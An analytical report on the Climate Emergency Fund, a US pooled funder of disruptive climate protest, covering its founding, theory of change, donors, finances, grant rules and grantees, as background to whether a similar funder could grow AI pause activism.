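# The Climate Emergency Fund and whether a similar funder could enlarge AI pause activism

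## What is the Climate Emergency Fund and why was it founded?

The Climate Emergency Fund (CEF) is a US charity that raises money from wealthy and small donors and gives it to groups that stage nonviolent, disruptive climate protests. Four people launched it in July 2019. It has since granted $22.5 million to 156 organisations, according to its *Case Statement* (2026), a brochure for prospective donors. Protesters from groups it has funded have thrown soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, blocked a main road into The Hague for weeks and interrupted the US Open tennis tournament.

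CEF is a pooled fund, which collects money from many donors and decides which groups receive it. This makes it easier to support protest groups, which are often new, with no staff or charitable status, and include some members who intend to break the law. Margaret Klein Salamon, who ran the fund from 2021 to 2026, said in Inside Philanthropy's *With a New Leader, Climate Emergency Fund Gets Back to the Streets* that more than a third of its grantees lacked 501(c)(3) status, the US tax status of a charity whose donors may deduct their gifts and whose political activity the law restricts. One grant, to volunteers protesting against the Line 3 pipeline in Minnesota, stalled for two weeks because the people handling the forms were at a camp with no phone signal. Few private donors would put up with that. A pooled fund's staff find and vet the groups and write the grant agreements on donors' behalf,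 and the donor's cheque goes to an ordinary charity. "We sort of protect the funders," Rory Kennedy, one of the founders, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review. CEF has no endowment, so it must raise all the money it grants.

Disruptive protest means nonviolent action that interrupts ordinary activity, whether or not it breaks the law. Examples include blocking a road and chanting until a politician leaves the stage. Civil disobedience is a narrower term for breaking the law deliberately, openly and nonviolently for a political purpose. Part of the case for funding either one rests on the radical flank effect, in which a movement's most confrontational groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. A road blockade might make a carbon tax look reasonable by comparison, or it might make all climate advocates look like a nuisance.

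CEF's history is also relevant to AI pause activism, meaning public campaigning and protest for a halt to developing the most capable AI systems. Whether a fund like CEF could make that movement much larger depends on what CEF's grants did for climate groups. The grants might have increased organising capacity (paid staff, trained volunteers, legal help and the money to mount actions), press attention or turnout (the number of people who attend a protest), and a group can gain any one of these without the others.

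### The founding

In November 2018 the Woolsey fire burned through the hills around Malibu, California. Trevor Neilson, an investor with a background in celebrity philanthropy, described in *Introducing the Climate Emergency Fund* how he fled by car with his wife and two-year-old son, in an evacuation of more than 250,000 people. Rory Kennedy, a documentary filmmaker and the daughter of Senator Robert F. Kennedy, also had to leave her Malibu home for a time, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Aileen Getty and Rory Kennedy Lead New Climate Fund to Support Activists* (2019).

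After the fire, the two of them discussed how to make people take the climate crisis seriously. Kennedy told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that they looked at past social and policy changes and found that hardly any had happened without street protests and some unrest. They took the idea to Aileen Getty, a granddaughter of the oil tycoon J. Paul Getty, who was already giving to environmental causes and provided most of the initial $600,000. Sarah Ezzy, vice president of Getty's foundation, had worked with her on climate giving for years and became the fourth founder.

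The fund went public on 12 July 2019. That day, Grandoni reported in the Washington Post article *Cash, banners and bullhorns* that it had committed to three grants. Two were for the New York City and Los Angeles chapters of Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement that began in Britain. The third, of $50,000, paid for an organiser to run social media for the Climate Mobilization, a US group that pressed local governments to declare a climate emergency. Salamon, a clinical psychologist, had founded the Climate Mobilization and was then its director. In August, IISD (2019), a sustainable development institute, listed her as a member of CEF's first advisory board as well. Two years later she was running the fund.

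Extinction Rebellion was the obvious group to fund in 2019. Its members had recently occupied Oxford Circus, Waterloo Bridge and other central London sites, and Parliament had then declared a climate emergency. Neilson credited the protesters with that declaration and with a similar one in New York City. Neither declaration cut emissions by itself, but the founders wanted to fund protests that stopped traffic and got politicians to respond.

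The founders' plans far exceeded the money they had. Neilson hoped to "catalyze hundreds — if not thousands" of new activist groups, and the founders told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that they wanted to support activists in 100 cities and towns. They offered three levels of grant, depending on a group's maturity. A school group could get bullhorns and printed banners, a group past its start-up phase could get help building a permanent structure, and an established group could get money for offices and salaries. For protesters who ended up in court, the fund arranged legal help through Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights, an advocacy group that Kennedy's mother had founded. Seven years later, the fund had supported 156 organisations, not all of them new.

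The founders objected to how other rich people spent their climate money. Giving to limit climate change in the US and Europe had doubled between 2013 and 2017, from $380 million to $775 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Some Climate Donors, Fed Up with “Gradualism,” Are Getting Behind Protest Movements*. But the large foundations favoured big environmental organisations and insider work, such as persuading utilities to use more renewable power, promoting carbon pricing and supporting climate diplomacy. Neilson called this approach "gradualist" and thought it insane in an emergency. Salamon complained more specifically that funders backed plans to cut emissions over several decades, when she wanted emissions eliminated in ten years or less.

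CEF's opening $600,000 was less than a thousandth of that $775 million, so it could never compete on the amount it gave. The founders bet that protest was cheap and that other donors had overlooked it. The fund still argues this, and its Case Statement cites a ClimateWorks estimate that only 1% of European foundation giving went to grassroots and movement building, with a fraction of that 1% reaching disruptive groups. The statement gives no equivalent figure for the US.

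A neglected cause isn't necessarily worth funding. Donors may avoid it because it achieves little for the money, or because it makes them nervous. Ezzy thought they were nervous: "It can be a little scary because it is disruptive," she told Grandoni. Getty said she didn't know whether protest would work, but she had concluded that the existing approach hadn't, and she preferred to try something else.

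### How the fund expects disruption to change policy

The core of CEF's theory of change (its account of how disruption leads to policy change) has stayed much the same since 2019. That year, CEF wrote on its website that disrupting everyday life was necessary to start a conversation about the climate crisis and so force a change of policy. The 2026 version has three steps: disruption brings press coverage, coverage sets the political agenda, and the agenda changes policy.

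The fund's staff offer two comparisons for the first step. One uses Google searches from April 2023, when Extinction Rebellion held The Big One, a peaceful mass protest in London, and Just Stop Oil interrupted the world snooker championship. The staff interpret the searches as showing that one person at the snooker could generate as much interest as 100,000 marchers (the fund's figure for the crowd). In the other comparison, which uses CEF's own grantees, the median disruptive grantee received 135 media mentions and the median non-disruptive one received eight.

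That gap is big, but the comparison is loose. It uses grantees from before and after early 2022, when CEF stopped funding non-disruptive groups, and some of the earlier grantees were working during the pandemic. Counting mentions also gives a hostile article the same weight as a friendly one.

In the second step, media coverage shapes the political agenda. Salamon told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that disruptive protest can "decide what is going to be talked about" by politicians and the media. The fund's staff also argue that protest can move a fringe policy into the Overton window, the range of policies that people regard as respectable at a given time. Another, psychological argument is that people who see their neighbours carrying on as normal conclude that nothing is badly wrong, until they see someone take a personal risk in a protest. In 2021, Salamon summed up her theory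 of change to Inside Philanthropy as "intervening in that collective denial".

The Climate Emergency Fund expects attention to turn into support if the protesters have a common-sense demand that is already popular. If most people dislike the demand, the fund's argument as written gives reason to expect only attention.

Disruption is supposed to change policy in two ways. It can do direct harm, by reducing a company's profits or damaging a politician's reputation. It can also strengthen moderates, by giving lobbyists and negotiators more bargaining power. The Climate Emergency Fund's *2023 Annual Report* claims that a movement with no disruptive wing can be "rendered toothless". This benefit to moderates is known as the positive radical flank effect. The fund's account leaves out the negative effect, in which disruption weakens moderates, although its website does describe disruption as forcing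 the public "to choose a side", and some people will presumably side against the movement.

The fund's favourite example is Just Stop Oil. CEF gave it seed funding, the first money a new group receives, before it has supporters who can pay for it. The group launched in April 2022 with a single demand, no new oil and gas licences in the North Sea, and spent two years blockading oil terminals, stopping traffic and interrupting sport. The fund counts at least 100,000 press mentions. In spring 2023 the Labour Party confirmed a pledge to end new licences, and it stood by this after winning the July 2024 election. The dates fit the theory, but they fit equally well with Labour making the same pledge without the protests.

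The first step needs almost no turnout, since one person at a snooker match is enough, but the fund also wants mass participation and talks of "exponential growth". It looks for groups that can carry out bold, targeted actions in countries where the climate movement is undeveloped, and for groups that can bring out large numbers where a healthy disruptive wing already exists. Its staff track how many people join and attend separately from media impact.

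CEF chooses groups, pays lawful expenses such as wages and training, and evaluates the results, but it does not plan or direct any of these protests. Ezzy told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the fund didn't know about the soup-throwing in advance. She thought this distance was a drawback, because donors and activists never designed anything together and the results were inconsistent.

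The fund has some influence over tactics. Since early 2022 it has supported only groups that use disruptive tactics or directly support groups that do, and applicants can read this policy. It also backs the Climate Resistance Incubator, a programme in which experienced movement strategists coach the core teams of new campaigns.

### Grantees and leaders

A few groups come up again and again in the fund's history:

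- Extinction Rebellion is an international movement with national and city chapters. Its Dutch chapter blocked the A12 road into The Hague day after day in autumn 2023.
- Just Stop Oil was the British campaign against new oil and gas licences. It disbanded in 2025.
- The A22 Network links national campaigns, Just Stop Oil among them, that follow the model of an earlier British group, Insulate Britain. CEF provided most of the seed funding for its launch.
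- Last Generation is the name that A22 campaigns use in Germany and Italy.
- Scientist Rebellion consists of scientists who take part in civil disobedience. In autumn 2022 it helped coordinate protests against private jets in several countries.
- Climate Defiance, a US group, launched in early 2023 with CEF seed funding. Its members interrupt politicians and officials at public events.
- Rising Tide Australia sends kayaks into the harbour at Newcastle, New South Wales, to obstruct the coal port. Thousands of people joined in 2025, by the fund's count.

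Most of the fund's grantees work outside the US. In *Fund Backed by Hollywood Stars Like Jane Fonda, Barbra Streisand Is Secretly*, an article for the conservative Washington Free Beacon, Catenacci (2026) counted 19 foreign grantees in the fund's tax filing for 2025.

Neilson, Kennedy and Ezzy formed the fund's first board, with Getty as an adviser. The pandemic and a period without a director then slowed the work until Salamon joined in 2021 as what the fund now calls its first executive director. Within a year, the fund adopted its disruption-only policy.

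The fund's early grants also went to groups such as Mothers Out Front and to organisers of the 2019 school strikes. Getty regarded almost any gathering in the street as a form of nonviolent protest. She told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that when the fund began to concentrate on particular kinds of activism, "it just didn't align with my values". She and Ezzy left the board in 2023. Rose Abramoff, a climate scientist who had been arrested seven times at protests, became board president that year.

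The Climate Emergency Fund (2026) announced in a letter dated 24 February 2026 that Philip Eubanks, Salamon's deputy and a former fundraiser for the Committee to Protect Journalists, would succeed her as executive director. Salamon became board chair and Abramoff became treasurer. The *2025 Annual Report* (Climate Emergency Fund, 2026) lists none of the four founders as board members.

Eubanks's two priorities for the first year are to present climate disasters as crimes for which someone is responsible and to fight the spread of data centres that run on fossil fuels, which the fund believes will "spark the next mass climate movement". CEF's grantees therefore oppose some of the same companies as AI pause activists, but they object to the source of the electricity, so a data centre running on solar power would resolve their complaint.

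## Who gives the fund its money, and how much has it raised?

The Climate Emergency Fund (CEF) took in about $27.3 million between its launch in July 2019 and the end of 2025. It has had more than 2,000 donors in a single year, but nine contributors gave 62% of the donated money in 2024. Annual revenue jumped in 2022, when the film director Adam McKay pledged $4 million, and has been lower every year since.

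### Seven years of accounts

CEF's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 is its Form 990, the yearly return in which a US charity reports its income, spending and domestic grants. Together with the 2023 return, it covers 2022 to 2024 and gives total contributions back to 2019. *Climate Emergency Fund*, a profile on the conservative website InfluenceWatch, reproduces the main figures from the 2020 return. The 2025 figures come from CEF's latest annual report, and auditors had not yet checked them.

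| Year | Revenue ($M) | Grants ($M) | Total spending ($M) | Net assets at year end ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.38 | – | 0.84* | 1.54* |
| 2020 | 1.45 | – | 2.21 | 0.78 |
| 2021 | 2.30 | 1.3 | 1.81* | 1.26* |
| 2022 | 6.05 | 5.00 | 6.06 | 1.25 |
| 2023 | 4.80 | 3.60 | 4.68 | 1.37 |
| 2024 | 5.64 | 4.32 | 5.37 | 1.64 |
| 2025 (unaudited) | 4.68 | 4.10 | 5.18 | 1.33 |

The figures with asterisks are calculated from those for the years around them. For example, CEF ended 2020 with $781,844 after spending $761,511 more than it received, so it must have started that year with about $1.54 million. The revenue figures for 2019 and 2021 include only contributions, but the fund had almost no other income in those years.

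In the fund's annual report for 2022, the opening net assets plus the change over the year don't equal the closing net assets. The tax return is consistent. It shows a deficit of $11,254 and closing net assets of $1,253,010, so the fund must have begun the year with $1,264,264. The return also lists $4,996,338 in grants for 2022, slightly less than the $5.2 million that Woody reported in Bloomberg's *Meet the Money Behind Disruptive Climate Protests*. The fund may have promised the difference that year and paid it later.

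There are also two sets of figures for 2024. The tax return shows net assets of $1.64 million, and the audited accounts show $1.93 million. The audited accounts add $710,000 that donors had promised and subtract $650,000 that the fund owed to grantees, which explains about $60,000 of the gap. Most of the rest is an extra $230,000 in cash. The audited accounts are "consolidated", meaning that they combine more than one legal entity, so a related organisation might hold that cash.

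This affects how much net assets appear to have fallen in 2025. They fell by about $300,000 according to the table, but by $596,000 according to the annual report, which compares 2025 with the audited 2024 figures. The larger figure is $102,000 more than the year's deficit of $494,000, and the report doesn't explain the difference. An audit may explain it. By any of these measures, CEF spent more than it raised in 2025.

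The brochure's figure of $22.5 million in total grants is roughly right. The grants in the table for 2021 to 2025 add up to $18.3 million, and the fund's total spending in 2019 and 2020, including costs other than grants, was about $3.1 million. It therefore can't have granted more than about $21.4 million by the end of 2025. The brochure dates from 2026, so grants made that year could explain the difference.

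Despite these problems, it is clear that the fund's revenue more than doubled in 2022 and its spending more than tripled. In 2025, revenue was 23% below the 2022 peak, though still about twice the 2021 level.

### What the money paid for

In 2025 CEF spent $5.18 million, which it divided as follows:

- Grants took 79%.
- Fundraising took 11%.
- Operations and administration took 8%.
- Communications and its own programme work took 2%.

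The share going to grants has changed little, from 82% in 2022 to 77% in 2023 and 80% in 2024. This might disappoint donors who want all their money to reach protesters, but vetting groups takes up a larger share of a small fund's money than of a large one's.

CEF's total fundraising costs also rose slightly, from about 10 cents per dollar donated in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025. The fund paid outside fundraisers $371,006 in 2022, its best year, and $4,000 in 2023, by which time it had a development director on its own payroll.

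### The donors

Aileen Getty was the fund's first large donor. Some accounts put her first gift at $500,000, while the Stanford Social Innovation Review later reported $600,000. Either would be between a fifth and a quarter of what CEF raised in 2019. By August 2022 she had given about $1 million in total. Her family name made the fund easier for critics to attack, but the fund had received $6.1 million by the end of 2021, so she accounted for no more than about a sixth of its money even before the big rise in giving.

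McKay became a far more important donor. He directed *Don't Look Up*, a satire in which politicians and the media ignore a comet heading for Earth, and he told Woody that incrementalism was "almost murderous". Besides a gift of $250,000, he pledged $4 million in September 2022, more than CEF raised in its first two years combined. Early in 2023, supporters gathered in Los Angeles to bid for film memorabilia and other things McKay owned, with the proceeds going to the fund. The auction was probably a minor source of money, since the 2023 return shows donated goods worth $119,076 and the same amount in income from fundraising events, presumably from the auction.

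It isn't clear how much of the $4 million McKay has paid. The public copies of the tax returns list the size of large contributions but not the donors' names. The largest contributor gave $1,961,486 in 2023, and the largest in 2024 gave $1,388,514. Neither amount is round, but they add up to exactly $3,350,000, which suggests that one donor was paying a round-number pledge in instalments. If that donor had also paid $650,000 in 2022, the total would match McKay's $4 million pledge. But this is a guess, and another donor could have made an unannounced pledge.

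CEF relied heavily on this contributor, whoever it was. The contributor's payment made up 41% of donations in 2023 and 25% in 2024. The share fell partly because the payment was smaller and partly because other donors gave more, increasing their total from $2.8 million to $4.2 million. That increase is the best sign in the accounts that the fund could attract money beyond its largest backer. Total contributions fell 16% the following year. If the instalments finished in 2024, their end would account for the fall.

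The 2024 return lists nine contributors who each gave more than 2% of the year's donations. They gave between $126,500 and $1.39 million each, for a total of $3.4 million. Some may not be individuals. CEF accepts money from donor-advised funds, which are accounts that people hold at a sponsoring charity and use to recommend gifts. A sponsor that passes on many people's gifts can appear as one contributor, so the true concentration could be somewhat lower than 62%.

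The return also includes a five-year test that the tax authorities use to check whether a public charity has broad support. The test excludes from public support anything a donor gave above 2% of the charity's total support over the period. For CEF between 2020 and 2024, that limit was about $408,000 per donor, and the amounts above it came to $6.2 million, or 31% of all contributions. The other 69% counted as public support, well above the third a charity needs to pass. Passing doesn't mean CEF could easily lose a major donor, since the first $408,000 from each one also counts as public support.

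Other named donors include Abigail Disney, a film producer and heiress, and Jeremy Strong, who played Kendall Roy in the television series *Succession*. McKay was an executive producer of the series, and both men joined CEF's board. The fund seems to have found much of its money through personal connections like this, starting with the founders' own. The musician Louise Harris also donated the proceeds of her climate song "We Tried" because taking part in direct action had convinced her that it worked.

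Woody reported that more than 2,000 donors gave to CEF in 2022, and that it also draws on family offices (firms that manage one family's wealth) and foundations. Most of these donors must have given modest amounts, since only about 70 contributors gave $5,000 or more in 2023. Even so, everyone outside the top nine gave a total of $2.1 million in 2024, enough to cover half of that year's grants.

Donors have also become more cautious about publicity. The Climate Emergency Fund reported a 5,000% increase in the number of anonymous donations in 2025, which it attributed to growing political hostility to climate activism in the US. The fund doesn't give the number for either year, so the increase could be from two donations to 102. The percentage also refers to the number of gifts, not their value. Total contributions fell that year, so anonymity may have kept some nervous donors giving without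 bringing in much new money.

### Living without an endowment

Many foundations have an endowment, a pool of invested money whose returns pay for grants every year. A foundation that spends 5% of its endowment annually would need about $104 million to support the $5.18 million that CEF spent in 2025. CEF has no endowment close to that size, and its investment income in 2025 was $37,982, less than 1% of its revenue.

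It also keeps little in reserve. At the end of 2025 it had $971,000 in cash and investments, enough for just over two months at that year's rate of spending. Donors had promised another $403,000, which would add about a month. A fund that believes it is responding to an emergency has good reason to spend quickly, but keeping so little means one donor's decision can change how much it grants within the year.

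A few large donors are also much easier to find than many small ones. If the fund had about as many donors in 2024 as in 2022, those outside the top nine gave roughly $1,000 each on average. CEF would have needed about 1,300 more donors giving that amount to replace its largest contributor. A small staff can keep in touch with nine donors and may meet a tenth at a dinner or on a film set. Finding 1,300 new donors requires advertising, mailing lists and years of work.

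The disadvantage is that large donors have their own opinions about what the money is for. Getty, for example, disagreed with the disruption-only policy, and she and Ezzy left the board in 2023. The 2024 return still lists her as a director, but that entry is probably out of date. The 2023 return lists eight directors over the year but gives the number at year-end as six, which fits her and Ezzy having left.

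CEF survived Getty's departure because McKay, a bigger donor, had made his pledge the year before. He wanted the kind of protest that Getty had doubts about, and he called for activists to "shut down the mechanisms" driving climate change. The timing was partly luck. If the disagreement had come in 2020, when the fund raised only $1.45 million, losing Getty could have forced it to choose between keeping its strategy and maintaining its grants. The tax returns don't show whether she stopped giving when she left.

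In its 2025 report, the fund asks supporters to commit to larger gifts over several years. This would make its income more predictable, but the fund would still depend on the same kind of donors.

### The targets

In 2019 the founders aimed to raise at least 100 times their first $625,000, or $62.5 million. By the end of 2025 CEF had raised about 44 times that first sum. At the 2025 rate, it would reach the target in the middle of 2033.

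Eubanks, the current executive director, has a different goal. He told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that CEF operates on about $5 million a year and estimates that $20 million a year could help it build a global climate movement. He wants to use the money to launch several groups at once, so that the movement is diverse and ordinary people can see themselves in it.

To reach $20 million, CEF would have to raise more than four times what it did in 2025 and more than three times what it did in its best year. The additional $15.3 million is what 11 more donors would give if each matched CEF's largest donor of 2024. The target isn't absurd by the standards of climate philanthropy, since it is less than 3% of what donors gave to limit climate change in the US and Europe in 2017. But CEF has been asking rich people for money since 2019, with famous board members and a lot of press coverage,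 and has found only one or two who give more than $1 million in a year. Its income has also fallen since 2022, so the target looks more like an estimate of what the movement could use than a forecast of what the fund will raise.

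## Who receives its grants, and what can the money be spent on?

The Climate Emergency Fund (CEF) gives money to protest groups and to the organisations that train and advise them. Its grants can't pay for anything illegal, and the protesters are unpaid volunteers. In 2025 the fund made 47 grants, averaging about $87,000, to 40 organisations. Few grants are close to that average, and the largest recent ones went to little-known training and research bodies.

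### From application to payment

Climate Emergency Fund's *Apply for a Grant* requires applicants to call for systemic change in response to the climate emergency, rely mainly on volunteers and have a new strategy that could grow very fast. The fund only supports disruptive activism, but organisations that assist it can also qualify, such as those that handle protest groups' press, build their digital tools or train people for a particular disruptive campaign. The fund strongly recommends asking for less than $100,000 and promises an answer in two to six weeks. Kindora, a database of grant funders, also lists a faster scheme for action supplies, which gave answers within two weeks and was open to organisations with budgets under $500,000 and, in special cases, to individuals.

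The fund then vets the group. Kennedy told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that this includes making sure the activists will "abide by certain rules and not be violent". Gayle reported in *Just Stop Oil’s ‘spring uprising’ protests funded by US philanthropists*, a Guardian article from April 2022, that the fund also did not "presently" support groups that let members conceal their identities during actions. Salamon gave no reason for this rule, but it fits the idea of civil disobedience as open law-breaking, and a group can't easily vouch for people it can't identify. The current application page still requires nonviolence but doesn't mention concealed identities, so the second rule may have lapsed.

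A US applicant needs a letter from the Internal Revenue Service confirming its nonprofit status, and a foreign applicant needs equivalent documents. A new protest group often has neither. It can instead use a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that receives and accounts for money on the group's behalf, usually for a fee. The group must then upload its agreement with the sponsor.

Fiscal sponsors make it possible to fund a group that has barely formed, but they also make the money harder to trace. CEF's tax return names the organisation that received each US grant, which may not be the group that spent it. One large recipient, the Oil and Gas Action Network, provides services, including fiscal sponsorship, to more than 40 organisations. The Treasury plans to revise Form 990 so that charities report these arrangements more clearly, according to Kohli's *Finally! The Trump Treasury Department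 Acts to Rein in Corrupt NGOs*, a post from the oil-industry project Energy In Depth.

Before receiving any money, the group signs a grant agreement and CEF approves its budget. The agreement limits the money to charitable and educational purposes and forbids any use that is or could be unlawful. At the end of the grant, the group reports its spending against each line of the budget. According to the 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the group also reports how many people attended its events, how many it trained and how much press coverage it received. The fund's totals, such as the 110,000 people it says its grantees mobilised in 2025, therefore probably depend on the groups' own counts.

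### Paying for groups that break the law

CEF is a 501(c)(3), so it can pay only for work that a charity could do itself. That can include lawful protest. But in 1975 the IRS ruled that an antiwar group couldn't qualify as a charity because its main activity was sponsoring demonstrations at which it urged people to break local laws. A fund that paid activists to block a road would also risk losing its charitable status.

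CEF deals with this by paying for the work that comes before a protest. A grant might pay an organiser to recruit 50 volunteers and train them in nonviolence. If ten of them later sit down in a road, they do it unpaid, and they and their group made that decision. Salamon told Gayle that when groups move on to "harder edged civil disobedience, that's their choice".

Between them, the fund's staff and published rules describe these permitted uses:

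- recruitment, training and political education
- wages for organisers and other core staff
- travel
- banners, art supplies and other materials
- help with the press
- insurance and bookkeeping

The fund seems to have become more careful about how it describes the limits on its grants. In 2022 Salamon said it funded "legal protest and disruption" as well as recruitment and staff. Climate Emergency Fund's *Frequently Asked Questions* now lists similar activities but adds "not protest itself". The difference may be small in practice, because the fund still pays for banners, which have little use except at protests.

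CEF won't fund some activities even though they are legal. Kindora lists litigation, bail funds, conservation projects, film and theatre, and app development, along with political campaigns. The ban on bail funds matters most to groups whose tactics lead to arrests. Just Stop Oil's organisers counted more than 1,000 arrests of about 400 people in the first month of their 2022 campaign. Under these rules, CEF's money could help recruit and train those people, but it couldn't bail them out or pay for a lawsuit. Other donors or the activists themselves had to cover those costs.

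Money is fungible, so if CEF pays a group's organiser, the group can spend its other donations on fines. The spending reports show where CEF's dollars went. They can't show what the group would have done without them. This doesn't make the grants illegal, but CEF chooses these groups because they are disruptive, and "we only fund legal activities" describes how its own money is spent more than what its grants make possible.

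These rules let CEF pay directly for organising capacity, apart from some kinds of legal help. It can pay someone to write press releases, though journalists decide whether to cover a protest. It can't pay people to attend, so it has to hope that paid organisers will bring volunteers.

### What $75,000 buys

The Climate Emergency Fund says that many of its grantees are volunteer groups that use the money to hire a few full-time staff.

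At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, which is not a CEF figure, a full-time US organiser earns $52,000 a year. If payroll taxes and insurance add 15%, the organiser costs $59,800 a year, or just under $5,000 a month. A $75,000 grant spent on nothing else would then pay for 15 months of full-time organising.

A real group would have other costs. A fiscal sponsor that charges 8% would take $6,000. If the group also spent $19,000 on training weekends, travel, banners, insurance and bookkeeping, it would have $50,000 left for wages, enough to employ one organiser for ten months or two for five. Many activists accept less than $25 an hour, which would make the grant last longer, but a typical grant still pays for a launch or a season of campaigning rather than a permanent staff.

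### Grant sizes

Salamon has said that grants are usually $50,000 to $100,000, while the application page gives a range of $25,000 to $85,000. The average grant in 2025 was $87,000, which is within the first range and slightly above the second. Some organisations received more than one grant, so the average per organisation was about $102,000.

Most grants to US groups fall outside Salamon's range. Grantable, another grants database, counts 77 US grants in the fund's tax returns for 2020 to 2024. Of these, 36 were below $50,000, 14 were between $50,000 and $100,000, and 27 were larger. In 2024 the average US grant was $154,000, but the median was $67,500. An applicant should probably expect a grant closer to the median, since the biggest grants mostly went to established organisations.

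The early figures are less certain. The fund is usually said to have made 26 grants in its first months, worth about $800,000 in total, or about $31,000 each. That total would be nearly everything it spent in 2019. In 2022 it is usually said to have funded 44 recipients. Its tax return for that year lists $5.0 million in grants, which would average about $114,000 per recipient.

The 2024 return gives the number of groups as 34 in one sentence and 49 in another, and elsewhere lists 18 US and 23 foreign organisations, a total of 41. The 34 was probably carried over from the previous year, because Climate Emergency Fund's *Form 990 (2023)* has the same sentence with the same number. One of the 18 US organisations is also listed twice, under the same tax number.

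These counts are still good enough to show that most groups don't get money for long. The fund's *Case Statement* gives a total of 136 different organisations for 2022 to 2025, while the yearly counts, using 49 for 2024, add up to 167. The totals differ by only 31, so at least three-quarters of the 136 must have received grants in only one of the four years. That is to be expected from a fund that specialises in seed funding, but it means that most groups had to find other money within a year or so, or shrink.

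### From street protest to training

After its early grants to Extinction Rebellion and to school and parents' groups, CEF ran Back to the Streets, a programme that helped young activists return safely to public demonstrations after the first pandemic lockdowns. An undated *Nonprofit World* grant listing describes this programme and also grants for campaigning, for pressing the media to tell the truth about the climate, and for "movement infrastructure", meaning services that several groups can share.

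In 2022 the fund focused on disruptive protest, much of it abroad. By late April it had granted $1.7 million to activists in 25 countries, Gayle reported, and had set aside $1.3 million of its giving for what it called a "spring uprising". British groups received $650,000, including about $200,000 for Extinction Rebellion and hundreds of thousands for Just Stop Oil. Nine groups in various countries were copying the road blockades of Insulate Britain, which the fund also supported.

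Since then the money has moved towards the US. Grantable's figures imply that US organisations received about $1.2 million in 2023, or 32% of that year's grants. Their share rose to 64% in 2024 and 76% in 2025. The list of US recipients in 2024 also looks quite different from the fund's public image:

| US recipient, 2024 | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| International Center on Nonviolent Conflict | $652,000 | Recruitment and training |
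| Center for the Working Poor | $406,000 | Research |
| Oil and Gas Action Network | $365,000 | Recruitment and training |
| Climate Defiance Action | $250,000 | Basebuilding |
| Climate Defiance Foundation | $243,292 | Basebuilding |
| New York Communities Organizing Fund (two grants) | $230,000 | Recruitment, training and rental space |
| Ayni Institute | $163,000 | Training |
| Yellow Dot Studios | $100,000 | Get out the vote |
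| Nine others | $357,500 | Mostly training and general support |

Climate Defiance received $493,292 through its two arms. Four groups that mainly teach, study or support protest received $1,586,000 between them, more than three times as much. They are the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, the Center for the Working Poor, the Oil and Gas Action Network and the Ayni Institute. According to CEF's annual report, the Oil and Gas Action Network has trained more than 5,000 people since it began.

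There are good arguments for this. A trainer can help many groups, while a protest group may collapse within a year, and an established nonprofit is easier to vet. But it is harder to tell what the money achieved. A donor who gives $50,000 to a new group that then blocks a coal port can at least see the blockade. If $652,000 goes to recruitment and training, the benefit depends on what the trainees do later, and they might have found training elsewhere.

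One grantee, Climate Defiance Action, is the political arm of Climate Defiance, according to a Washington Free Beacon article quoted in Instapundit's *HOLLYWOOD STARS PUT BIG MONEY BEHIND CLIMATE ACTIVISTS*. A charity can legally fund such a group if it restricts the money to charitable uses, as CEF's grant agreement does. The same article reports that the IRS granted Climate Defiance tax-exempt status only in July 2025, so earlier grants to the group may have relied on a sponsor or a pending application.

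The other is Yellow Dot Studios, a nonprofit that CEF donor and board member Adam McKay founded to make climate videos. The fund's conflict-of-interest policy requires directors to disclose such ties and bars them from voting on the matter. A 501(c)(3) may also pay to encourage people to vote, as long as it doesn't favour a candidate. The grant could be proper, but it is an odd choice under the disruption-only policy.

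### The Climate Resistance Incubator

CEF's largest initiative is the Climate Resistance Incubator, which gives free coaching to the core teams of new campaigns and accounts for some of the money for training. Its leaders are Paul Engler, founder of the Center for the Working Poor; Carlos Saavedra, founder of the Ayni Institute; and Varshini Prakash, co-founder of the Sunrise Movement, a US youth climate group.

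CEF gave Engler's and Saavedra's organisations $569,000 in 2024. Some or all of this may have paid for the Incubator's early work, since the stated purposes were research and training, but neither the return nor the 2025 annual report lists a separate budget for the Incubator.

The model is the Sunrise Movement. Salamon told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that Sunrise spent a year in incubation before its launch, with a lot of help from Momentum, a training organisation that Engler and Saavedra co-founded. During incubation, a movement's founders work out what the fund calls its "DNA", roughly the strategy and rules that let new chapters form without constant central instruction. If this works, the movement can grow much faster than its paid staff.

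The Incubator looked for gaps in the climate movement and chose two to work on. It wants groups to organise around climate disasters as political events, and cities to become centres of resistance to authoritarianism as well as models of climate policy. It then recruited six coaches and took on four core teams. The Climate Emergency Fund (CEF) names two of the teams, the Campus Climate Network and the Climate Revolution Action Network of New Jersey. In 2026 all four were running campaigns while CEF tried to raise early-stage money for them. Grantable's *Climate Emergency Fund Grants* also lists start-up grants of $25,000 to $100,000 for emerging campaigns, including ones against data centres.

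Some of the Incubator's work in 2025 had little to do with the climate. It trained more than 1,500 people in how movements have resisted democratic decline, and gave free advice to the Women's March, the 50501 group behind the "No Kings" protests and a group of National Park Service staff. This work might bring new people into climate protest or spread the Incubator's coaches across too many causes. The four teams have only just started their campaigns, so it's too early to tell whether any of them will become another Sunrise.

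### Recipients abroad

In 2024 CEF gave $1,549,770 to 23 foreign organisations. Its public return lists $1,342,770 for Europe, $97,000 for North America outside the US, $75,000 for the Pacific and $35,000 for sub-Saharan Africa. It gives the purpose in a few words, such as "recruitment and training", and doesn't name the organisations.

Catenacci reported that CEF had mistakenly shared a copy of its 2025 filing that named 19 foreign recipients, which received $964,200 in total. They received an average of about $51,000 each, compared with about $149,000 for the fund's 21 US organisations. Foreign groups fell from 23 of 41 recipients in 2024 to 19 of 40 in 2025, and their share of the money fell from 36% to 24%.

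Catenacci called the list "secret", but he also noted that CEF had no duty to disclose it. On Form 990, a charity must publish the name and address of any US organisation that receives more than $5,000, along with the amount and purpose of the grant. If the recipient is foreign, the public has a right to see the region, amount and purpose, but not the name. The blank spaces in the 2024 return are therefore normal and don't show that CEF was breaking any rule.

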